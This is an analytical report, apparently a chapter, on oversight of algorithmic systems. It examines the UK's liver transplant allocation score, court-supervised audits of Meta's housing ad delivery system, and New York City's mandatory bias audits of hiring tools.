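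The 90-month review also records that an untested change was accidentally made to the liver software on 11 September 2019, when new schemes for kidneys and pancreases went live. The change altered how many patients appeared as named candidates, and NHS Blood and Transplant removed it eight days later.

### Did fewer people die waiting?

The review follows adults on the ordinary waiting list for a year after they join it. Each year in the table starts on 20 March. The remaining patients left the list for other reasons.

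| Joined the list | Transplanted within a year | Died or became too ill | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 19% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 18% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | 14% |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 16% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 19% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 20% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 27% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 25% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 26% |

The third column includes people who deteriorated so fast that they moved to the super-urgent list, so not all of them died. The figure was flat at 10.9% over the three years before the scheme. It was 7.1% among people who joined in the scheme's first two years and 9.2% among those who joined between March 2020 and September 2024. Chance would not easily explain either fall from 10.9%. But more than half of the early improvement has gone, and the two-year evaluation by Allen and colleagues, which found a highly significant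 drop in deaths, covered the period when the scheme's results were best.

If the old rate had continued, about 682 of the 6,238 people who joined the waiting list by September 2024 would have died or become too ill for a transplant within a year. The actual number was 534. The scheme can't be credited with the whole difference of 148, because the entire country switched at once and left no control group. The pandemic also disrupted transplants. NHS Blood and Transplant suspended offers to named patients from 27 March to 9 July 2020, and in January 2021 centres suspended non-urgent patients.

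The last column is less encouraging, with about a quarter of recent patients still waiting after a year, compared with 14% just before the scheme. A score can't increase the number of livers available, and the decline in transplants may have little to do with the ranking. Still, a monitor who looked only at deaths would miss that decline.

Survival at 90 days and one year after transplant has not changed significantly. Allen and colleagues count this as a success, since a scheme that favours sicker patients might have lowered it. But the score is based on the extra life expected over five years, and the review follows transplant recipients for only one. The first recipients reached five years in March 2023, so predicted and actual five-year survival could now be compared by age, which would be the most direct test of the score. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*,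 British policy is to judge an offering scheme by survival from the day a patient joins the list. Allen and colleagues found better survival on that measure (p = 0.005), but over a short period.

### Liver cancer, and the corrections of 2022 and 2023

The best-known correction concerned people with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. Monitoring suggested that the score was giving them too few offers. In a joint response to the later review, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups describe this as an unintended consequence that NHS Blood and Transplant had tried to fix, and ask whether the fix worked.

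The original cancer model used only 660 cancer registrations, compared with 3,859 for other chronic liver disease, according to a paper that NHS Blood and Transplant prepared for the Liver Advisory Group, apparently in 2020. By then the statisticians had 1,234 cancer registrations and could re-estimate the weights. The new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022.

The quarterly figures in the 90-month review, when added up, give the shares of patients who received a transplant within a year of joining the list. These shares partly answer the patient groups' question.

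| Joined the list | Liver cancer | Chronic liver disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2016/17 | 76% | 71% |
| 2018/19 | 80% | 75% |
| 2019/20 | 69% | 72% |
| 2020/21 | 55% | 65% |
| 2021/22 | 64% | 60% |
| 2022/23 | 67% | 61% |
| 2023/24 | 68% | 62% |

Cancer patients did fall behind. Of those who joined the waiting list in 2020/21, about 20% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year, twice the share among people with chronic liver disease. Cancer patients then regained their lead, but much of this recovery came before the new estimates were introduced. Of the 95 cancer patients who joined between March and September 2021, 64% had a transplant within a year, and for all of them that year ended before the change.

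The pandemic may explain part of both the fall and the recovery, since centres had suspended some cancer patients as non-urgent and reinstated them in April 2021. Centres may also have helped the recovery by giving cancer patients livers that the score doesn't allocate, since these figures cover both kinds of donor. The update may have prevented another fall, but the totals can't show that it did.

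The re-estimated models for patients without cancer gave weight to being in hospital because it was a statistically significant predictor of survival. On 23 May 2023, after discussions in the monitoring committee and the advisory group's core group, NHS Blood and Transplant set that weight to zero. A plausible but undocumented reason is that being an inpatient is a poor basis for priority, even though it predicts survival. It depends partly on how readily the local hospital admits people, and a centre could raise a patient's score by admitting them.

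### Does the score favour older patients?

Before the scheme, people aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than people over 60, according to BBC figures cited in Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* puts the gap under the scheme at 156 days. In the 90-month review, the age mix of people receiving livers from brain-injured donors differed significantly between years (p < 0.001), but the age of adults joining the list did not, with a yearly median between 54 and 56.

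In March 2023, Attia, Rowe and colleagues, who were outside the monitoring committee, objected in The Lancet to some of the score's results and to its lack of transparency (*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, 2023). In 2024 the same five doctors and four others published a modelling study of people assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023. They combined representative synthetic data with complete records for 1,808 patients who were ill enough to join the list, and calculated the score each patient would have received.

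| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival after a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two age groups were equally ill by UKELD, a British measure of liver disease severity that ignores age. Both had a median UKELD of 56. Yet older patients could get an allocation score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

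These are two separate complaints that need different remedies. In their joint response, the patient groups blame the five-year limit, which the designers adopted because they lacked longer-term data. That limit explains why predicted survival after a transplant is almost identical in the two age groups. But nearly all of the gap in scores comes from the prediction of how long each group would live without a transplant. The score rates a younger person as far safer to leave waiting than an older person with the same disease.

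That prediction may be right. Older people may well die sooner at the same UKELD, because they are frailer in ways that blood tests miss. According to the modelling study, however, follow-up was limited and waiting-list data can be biased. For example, if doctors used to transplant the sickest young patients quickly, those who stayed on the list would have been healthier, and a model trained on them would overestimate how long a very sick young person can wait. The data cannot show how long the patients who received livers quickly would have survived without them. The critics' study cannot settle whether the prediction is right either, because it compares scores with one another and not with later deaths.

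Some of the criticism goes further than the evidence. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they are. They quote Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the Financial Times that for anyone under 45 "it is impossible for you to score high enough" for priority. In the Edinburgh data, about three-quarters of the younger group scored below 1,095 and about three-quarters of the older group scored above 1,116, which is a severe disadvantage but not an absolute bar. The patient groups' testimonials come from people who had transplants at 27, 39, 41 and 46, although some of them may have received livers outside the scored scheme.

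Narayanan and colleagues are more convincing on transparency, where they argue that anyone can understand how such a system behaves without seeing inside it. They describe a patient who used an app to learn how the score treated younger people. With a calculator for the score, patients can test the effect of age themselves by changing only the age and comparing the results.

### The replies

NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) answered the first criticism in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, a letter published in The Lancet that July. According to one later account, they argued that younger people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and may do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. The evaluation by Allen and colleagues lists one of the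 four, Varuna Aluvihare, as a member of the groups that developed or monitored the scheme. Aluvihare therefore had a stake in the scheme, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

According to the critics' own study, death rates became equal across the age range after 2018, and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. These findings are the strongest defence of the scheme. If it had simply let young people die to save older ones, the death rate should have been higher among the young. Equal rates suggest that livers moved towards people who had previously been at greater risk.

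But even with equal death rates, someone who dies at 30 loses more years than someone who dies at 65, and that should matter in a scheme that aims to maximise years of life. Death rates also leave out what happens to people who survive a long wait. One patient in the joint response waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had made plans for suicide while on the list. Five-year survival is a proxy and, like cost in the Obermeyer study, it doesn't capture everything it is meant to measure.

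### The formal review

By spring 2024, NHS Blood and Transplant was referring to a formal review. Patients saw draft recommendations in September 2025, and PSC Support, the charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts, replied on 29 September in *NLOS*. Doctors typically diagnose the disease in people in their twenties or thirties, so these patients have a direct interest in how the score treats age.

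The draft proposed a large change, from a score based on benefit to one based mainly on need. According to PSC Support, it also recommended:

- no longer using age as an unadjusted variable
- adding quality of life and further clinical factors
- extra points for diagnoses that the score serves badly
- an appeals process
- a tool for calculating priority scores

PSC Support welcomed most of this, with conditions. It wanted centres to keep control of the livers they now allocate themselves until the new system had proved fair, because doctors had used those livers to help patients with PSC. It also agreed with the review that there is not yet a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose.

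Moving to allocation by need would not by itself help younger patients, because their low scores come mostly from the prediction of survival without a transplant, which is the measure of need. If the new score kept the same model, older patients would still come first. If it used UKELD alone, the two age groups in the Edinburgh data would be level. The recommendation on age therefore matters more to younger patients than the change of goal. The move could also have a drawback, since allocation by benefit did better than allocation by need in the original simulation. NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were examining the likely effects of the recommendations in November 2025, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*.

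In the bulletin for December 2025 and January 2026, Manas announced that the review committee had finished and that implementation would follow. The bulletin included thanks to the committee and to Douglas Thorburn, a co-author of the favourable two-year evaluation. Leadership of the next phase went to Lisa Mumford, a senior statistician at NHS Blood and Transplant, and Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 criticism in The Lancet. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a July 2026 paper, still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

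### Who found the problems, and how long did correction take?

Internal monitoring worked best on faults that showed up in its own figures. The untested software change lasted eight days, and the weight for inpatients lasted less than eight months. The cancer problem took longer to fix: new estimates were in preparation in 2020 but weren't used for patients until October 2022, at least 21 months later. Insiders seem to have found the problem before the critics did, because The Lancet accepted the critics' letter only in January 2023.

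Outsiders made the public case about the age gap. The monitors had the data, and Allen and colleagues say the monitors investigate signs that some patients may be losing out. But the gap followed from the scheme's models and time limit, and the scheme was doing well on the measures its designers had chosen. The draft recommendation on age came sixteen months after the modelling study. The change had still not taken effect by July 2026, more than eight years after the scheme's launch.

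Fixing a fault sometimes took longer than finding it. PSC Support, citing the draft review, says that changes agreed by the advisory group had gone unimplemented for more than five years, and calls for computer systems that can keep up with such changes. The changes also need testing before they go live, as the eight days in September 2019 showed.

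## What did court-ordered checks of Meta's housing ads establish?

The liver scheme's operator monitors it with help from the doctors who use it. In June 2022, a US federal court approved a stricter arrangement for housing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, a settlement that required Meta, which owns both platforms, to submit its figures to an outside firm. The government had sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing and housing advertising based on race, sex and several other characteristics. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which summarises such cases, the suit was the government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the act.

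The government objected to tools that let advertisers choose audiences by protected characteristics or find people similar to their existing customers. It also objected to the software that decides which members of the chosen audience see an ad, and the outside checks dealt with that software. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054 and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would make the people who see a housing ad more similar to the people eligible to see it.

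### How an auction can skew an audience

Whenever Meta has space to show someone an ad, it runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score rates the ad's images and text. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta's software chooses the bid for each person.

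An advertiser can therefore target everyone and still reach mainly one group. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05, and Meta predicts that 3% of women and 2% of men will click on it. The ad is worth 10 × 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.35 when the viewer is a woman and 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 when the viewer is a man. If the best rival ad is worth 0.30 for both, Meta shows the housing ad to every woman and no men.

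The Variance Reduction System (VRS) multiplies the bid. If it multiplies the bid for men by 1.5, the ad's value rises to 0.35 and men see it too. If it instead multiplies the bid for women by 0.8, the value falls to 0.29 and women stop seeing it. Both changes treat men and women equally, but after the second, nobody sees the ad.

The software that adjusts the bids does not receive anyone's race or sex. Meta periodically measures who has seen the ad so far. A machine-learning model combines that measurement with a numerical summary of the next potential viewer and raises or lowers the bid. For the measurements, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. If the estimate gives someone more than a 50% chance of belonging to a group, Meta counts that person as a member.

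### How the settlement measures a fair audience

The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. An impression is one showing of an ad. For each group, the settlement compares two shares:

eligible ratio = the group's impressions of *all* ads in the past 30 days ÷ the whole eligible audience's impressions of all ads

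delivery ratio = the group's impressions of *this* ad ÷ this ad's total impressions

The variance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad with 40% of its impressions going to men and 60% to women, when the eligible ratio is 50% for each. The variance (a term that normally means something else in statistics) is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible ratio.

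This baseline gives more weight to people who use the platforms heavily. If 100 eligible men saw 100 ads each last month and 100 eligible women saw 150 each, the eligible ratio is 40% men to 60% women. An ad delivered in those proportions has a variance of zero, even though equal numbers of men and women were eligible.

The variance can also be low when an ad completely excludes a small group. The formula uses four categories for race (White, Hispanic, African American and other). If one of them accounts for 5% of eligible impressions and the ad reaches nobody in it, the variance can still be as low as 5%, because that group's share falls by 5 points and the shares of the others rise by a total of 5 points.

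Coverage is the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a limit. The settlement uses limits of 10% and 5%, and its coverage targets rose in three steps during 2023. For example, the Justice Department (2023) told the court that at least 72.2% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions would have to be within the 10% limit on race by April, and at least 81.0% by December. Under the December target, up to 19% of these ads could still exceed the 10% limit.

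### Who checked, and with what powers?

Every four months, Meta had to report whether it had met the targets, and an independent reviewer had to verify the report. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, which could have compromised the reviewer's independence, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. If the two sides could not agree, the court would choose. The agreement excluded anyone who had worked for either side on the case, and candidates had to disclose any other work for either side in the past five years. The parties agreed on Guidehouse, a consulting firm.

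On paper, Guidehouse, the reviewer, had good access. It could ask for any information it considered necessary to verify the targets, and a judge would settle any dispute over a request. The government also had a strong position at the start, because the settlement would have lapsed if the parties had failed to agree on targets, and the Justice Department had said it would then take the case to court.

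Enforcement became slower once the targets were in place. If Meta missed its targets for one period, it only had to explain why and say how it would fix the problem. After two missed periods in a row, either side could start the dispute procedure, which allowed at least 60 days for talks before either could go to the judge. Meta could therefore have missed its targets for about ten months before the court considered the matter. The government also gave up the right to sue over the same allegations while the agreement was in force.

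### What Guidehouse verified

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (1 March 2024) covers September to December 2023, the first period with the eight final targets. Meta met all of them.

| Variance limit | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Achieved | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
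| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Guidehouse recalculated every figure and found a 0.0% difference from Meta's each time, but it used totals that Meta had compiled for each ad. If Meta had miscounted the impressions that went to each group, the recalculation would have reproduced the mistake.

Records on individual users were not available. Meta said that, because of limits on data storage, the full list of eligible people exists only briefly before its software takes a sample. Guidehouse's right to request information was of little use for records that Meta did not keep.

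As a substitute, Guidehouse invented a population of one million users and 1,000 housing ads. Meta ran these synthetic data through its software, and Guidehouse compared the output with its own calculations. The samples Meta drew had the right mix of sexes and races, and Guidehouse's race estimates closely matched Meta's. The synthetic data also led to the discovery of a real fault, so Imana and colleagues undersell this part of the work when they describe the reviewer's job as simply recomputing Meta's figures.

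Meta's software estimates the eligible ratio from a sample of 6,000 people, or from the whole eligible audience if that is smaller. While looking into Guidehouse's results, Meta found that the software often returned samples with too few people. Between 24 November and 31 December 2023, only 73.2% of samples were complete, and about 10% contained less than three-quarters of the people requested. The software should have raised an alert if more than 1% of samples in 24 hours were that small, but it had returned such samples without doing so.

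To test whether the fault could have changed the verdict, Guidehouse counted every ad with a sample of fewer than 385 people as exceeding the limits, as a worst case. It then scaled up the effect from those 38 days to the full 122. Coverage fell by at most 0.13 percentage points, while Meta's narrowest margin over a target was 1.2 points.

That is good evidence that Meta met its targets, but weaker evidence that the figure for each ad was accurate. A sample of 385 people has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, as large as the stricter variance limit, and Guidehouse made no adjustment for incomplete samples above that size. These errors probably didn't make Meta's overall results look better than they were. In the synthetic data, Meta's sampling lowered the measured coverage for race at the 5% limit from 61.3% to 58.3%.

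Meta also adds random noise to the race totals so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. In Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report in the series, Meta processed the same synthetic data 30 times, and one ad's measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. On average, the noise made Meta's results look worse, lowering coverage at the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. According to Imana and colleagues, the VRS itself uses similarly noisy figures to adjust ad delivery, and Meta has not told the reviewer how strong its privacy setting is.

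Guidehouse's work was therefore narrow verification. It can't show how much of the coverage was due to the VRS, because some ads would have had a low variance without it. Guidehouse also received no information about costs.

### What happened when outsiders ran the same ads twice

Imana and colleagues investigated both questions with no more access than an ordinary advertiser has. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as housing, which switched on the VRS, and once without the label. Real housing ads must carry the label, so they could not be run without the VRS. The team instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected the hair ad to go mainly to Black women and the golf ad to White men.

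The team used North Carolina's voter records to build audiences of 30,000 people with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their region. The researchers took only Black voters from some regions and only White voters from others, so that they could infer a viewer's race from their region. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The team tested each of six ads for two characteristics (race and sex) on three audiences, which made 36 paired campaigns.

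For race, the variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs without the VRS. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15, which suggests that the system reduces the variance. For sex, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the VRS, so high coverage for sex is weak evidence that the system is working.

One step in this calculation is circular. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads that ran with the VRS on, which was 42% Black and 58% White. If the VRS had steered every ad towards the same wrong mix, it would still have looked accurate. A separate check gave a similar result. Meta could match only some of the voters to accounts, and the matched audiences were about 43% Black and 57% White.

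On average, with the VRS on, an ad's reach (the number of different people who saw it) was 9.82% lower and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12.02% higher. These are largely the same finding, because when a fixed budget reaches 9.82% fewer people, the cost per person rises by about 11%. The paper gives no margin of error for either average, though most pairs moved in the same direction.

To test whether this cost was avoidable, the researchers split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex. In most comparisons, the split reached more people in every group than a single $20 campaign with the VRS. Meta would have to split the budget itself, because advertisers often don't know the race of their audience and Meta bars housing advertisers from targeting by sex. The researchers do not propose this as a finished solution, and an equal split of money does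 not guarantee equal impressions. But the result suggests that Meta could have reduced the variance more cheaply.

### Employment and credit ads

The settlement covers only housing. In October 2023, Roy Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta had also launched the VRS for employment and credit ads in the United States. Meta had no legal duty to do this, and no court set targets for it.

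Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label, with three audiences.

| Label | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None (VRS off) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Against the estimated baseline of 42%, the employment and credit versions still had a variance above 10%. The test was small and used a single ad, but the gap between the housing label and the others was consistent. Most likely, Meta tolerates more variance where nobody has set it a limit. Meta never published a target for these ads, so the test does not show that it broke a promise. The test suggests that the settlement's targets, and the checks on them, had an effect that a voluntary extension of the same technology did not.

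### What the terms allow, and what Meta did

Imana and colleagues also found three gaps in the settlement itself. The evidence that Meta made use of them varies from gap to gap.

The settlement measures variance by impressions rather than by the number of people who see an ad. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women have equal impressions, so the variance is zero when the baseline is also equal. Measuring variance by reach would fix this. Nobody has shown that Meta delivers ads as in this example. In the paired campaigns, the VRS lowered reach, but the results did not show that it did so by repeating ads to the same few people.

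Coverage counts every ad equally, however many people see it, so Meta could in principle meet its targets with small campaigns and let the largest ones exceed the limits. The researchers estimated the effect using about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and audience figures. The largest 19% of these ads accounted for 78.9% of their 1.3 billion impressions, so a platform could reach 81% coverage while leaving nearly four-fifths of impressions outside the limit. Leaving out 19% of ads at random would affect only 19% of impressions.

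There is no evidence that Meta selected ads like this. The Justice Department announced that the VRS would operate on all housing ads, and in Guidehouse's table coverage is slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider group. This difference is evidence against a bias towards the very smallest ads, but it doesn't show how campaigns with a million impressions were treated. Guidehouse already receives the number of impressions for each ad, so it could easily resolve the matter by reporting what share of all impressions came from ads within the limits.

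The settlement also permits levelling down, which means achieving equality by giving the better-served group less, because it doesn't require the total number of impressions to stay the same. The researchers have direct evidence of this from the hair-product ad, whose reach they compared by race and by sex in three audiences each. In four of the six comparisons, both groups saw less of the ad with the VRS on. In a fifth, one group's reach fell a lot and the other's did not rise enough to offset it. This shows that the VRS can level down, but six comparisons with one ad cannot show how often it does so for housing ads.

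The VRS also does not account for disability, national origin or combinations of characteristics, according to *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a summary for lawyers and regulators that two of the study's researchers commented on. For example, if the eligible audience were split equally by race and sex, an ad shown only to Black men and White women, in equal numbers, would have no variance on either measure, even though no Black woman would see it.

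### How far the test can be trusted

None of the ads in the experiment was for housing, and all were small, short and confined to one state. The VRS takes a few hours to start working, so its full effect on variance and cost may be larger than the effect measured over a 24-hour campaign. The team showed the two versions of each ad to different random audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers could also have differed between the two audiences. To save money, the team did not repeat the race tests with the regions swapped, although earlier research had found that swapping made little difference.

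The method also assumes that the housing label affects only whether Meta applies the VRS. If Meta treats labelled ads differently in any other way, the researchers would wrongly attribute the effect to the VRS. They later corrected an error in their figures for the hair ad's reach and cost among men, and report that their conclusions still hold. They have published their data, so others can check the results.

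The paper contains no reply from Meta. The company could add useful information, since it knows the true eligible ratios and what each impression cost.

### Did oversight end in June 2026?

The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Searches of news reports and official websites turn up no record that it ended on that date, that the court extended it, or that Meta has switched off the VRS.

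Public reporting had declined well before then. Guidehouse verified compliance for January to April 2024 in its fourth report and for May to August in its fifth. In December 2025, the official case page, the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, still listed only the first five reports. Three more four-month periods had ended by August 2025, and the whole agreement was long enough for ten. Federal prosecutors in New York have a separate news page for the case, the Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, and its last update is dated 24 January 2025. Meta promised in December 2023 to post future reports on its own page, but by July 2026 it had added nothing there.

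Guidehouse may have written the missing reports but nobody published them, or the reviews may have stopped. Meta's duty to keep the information it gave the reviewer ended with the agreement, so evidence about those years could now disappear. It would be simpler to check whether the VRS still runs, because anyone with an advertising account could repeat the paired campaigns at $20 an ad.

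## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to any employer in the city that relies heavily on software to choose whom to hire or promote, whereas the Meta settlement bound only one company. The law requires employers to have an outsider audit the software for bias every year and to publish the results, but unlike the settlement, it sets no target for them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

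### Which tools the law covers

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines which tools the law covers. A tool counts only if a computer helped to choose its inputs or their weights. A points table that a committee wrote is therefore exempt, even if it screens out most applicants. The tool's score or recommendation must also be the sole factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or override a conclusion based on other factors.

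If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%, the law applies because the score counts for the most. If the employer changes the weights to 40%, 40% and 20%, the law no longer applies, even though the score still counts for 40%. Two employers can therefore use the same product while only one needs an audit.

Employers that use a covered tool must have had it audited within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The rule does not require auditors to be accredited.

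Employers must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of their website and keep it there for at least six months after they last use the tool. They must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it, and a notice on the website is enough. Employers don't have to offer an alternative selection process, but if they do, the notice must explain how to ask for it. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

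### How the impact ratio works

The central figure in every audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

The earlier selection rates of 20% and 16% give a ratio of 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8. Under federal guidelines, a lower ratio generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group, though the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) calls this "four-fifths rule" a rule of thumb.

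Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits. DCWP's guidance says employers don't have to act on the results, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. In a hypothetical example in DCWP's rule, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though doing so might break other laws.

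When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large gap in selection rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the selection rates are 15% and 5% and the ratio is 0.33.

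The ratio also does not measure accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group. The law requires ratios only for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, so an audit could miss a tool that rejected everyone over 55 or everyone with a disability.

Ratios for small groups can be missing or unreliable. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that published reports omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. When a small group is included, its ratio can mean little because one selection can change it substantially. In another of DCWP's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

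Chance alone can push ratios below 0.8 in larger groups too, because auditors compare each group with the one that has the highest rate. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a 40% chance of selection, and each of the 14 combinations of sex and race has 50 applicants. The best group's rate will typically be about 52% and the worst group's about 28%, a ratio of 0.54. The rule doesn't require auditors to test whether such a gap is larger than chance would produce.

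### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

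These low numbers don't establish widespread disobedience, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered and nobody outside can see how much weight the employer gives the tool's score. If 20 of those 267 employers used covered tools, 14 audits would mean that 70% complied, but if 200 did, only 7% complied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't.

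They list seven innocent or guilty explanations for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit and kept the result private, sent its notices by post or e-mail, or put the documents where nobody could find them. (The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen notices sent to applicants.)

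The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some employers' reasons for thinking so are probably wrong. According to *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), published by the accountants' society NYSSCPA, Ben Fichter of the auditing firm ConductorAI said many employers argued that their tool did not entirely replace human decisions. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that leaves the final decision to a person but counts for more than any other factor.

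Some employers appear to hide bad results. In the published reports, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. (The study also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but nine low ratios would leave about 98%.) Yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Another employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

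Most of the employers in the sample had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants. It is also limited because the law was less than five months old at the time.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and type of job. Eleven firms carried out the audits. The search took hundreds of hours, because DCWP keeps no public collection and some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

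In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study's figure of nine out of 386, or 2.3%, counts individual ratios rather than audits. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations. If 2.3% of all ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about four audits in ten would contain at least one. The 53% is therefore not much higher than the earlier figure would suggest, and some of the low ratios will be due to chance. None of the low ratios came from comparing women with men overall.

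The quality of the data is a bigger worry. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and several had more applicants with missing data than without. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If *s* of *a* known applicants from a group were selected and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*).

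Suppose a tool selects 40 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. The sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, its selection rate for women would be 36 ÷ 250 = 14.4% and the ratio would be 0.72. If it selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.72.

On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. If they are distributed across groups like the other applicants, the figure falls to 28%. Audits with this much missing data can't show whether the tools discriminate.

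Even with complete data, an audit may reveal little about the employer that posts it, because the rule lets employers pool data from everyone who uses the same tool, including employers with different cut-off scores. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer whose website they were on. Some reports from different employers contained many identical results, which pooling may explain. The same auditor, DCI Consulting Group, produced all of these reports.

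Employers that lack enough data of their own may use test data. About 16% of reports did, and the rule sets no standard for how realistic such data must be. In one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator instead of the tool, so the audit could not have detected bias in the tool.

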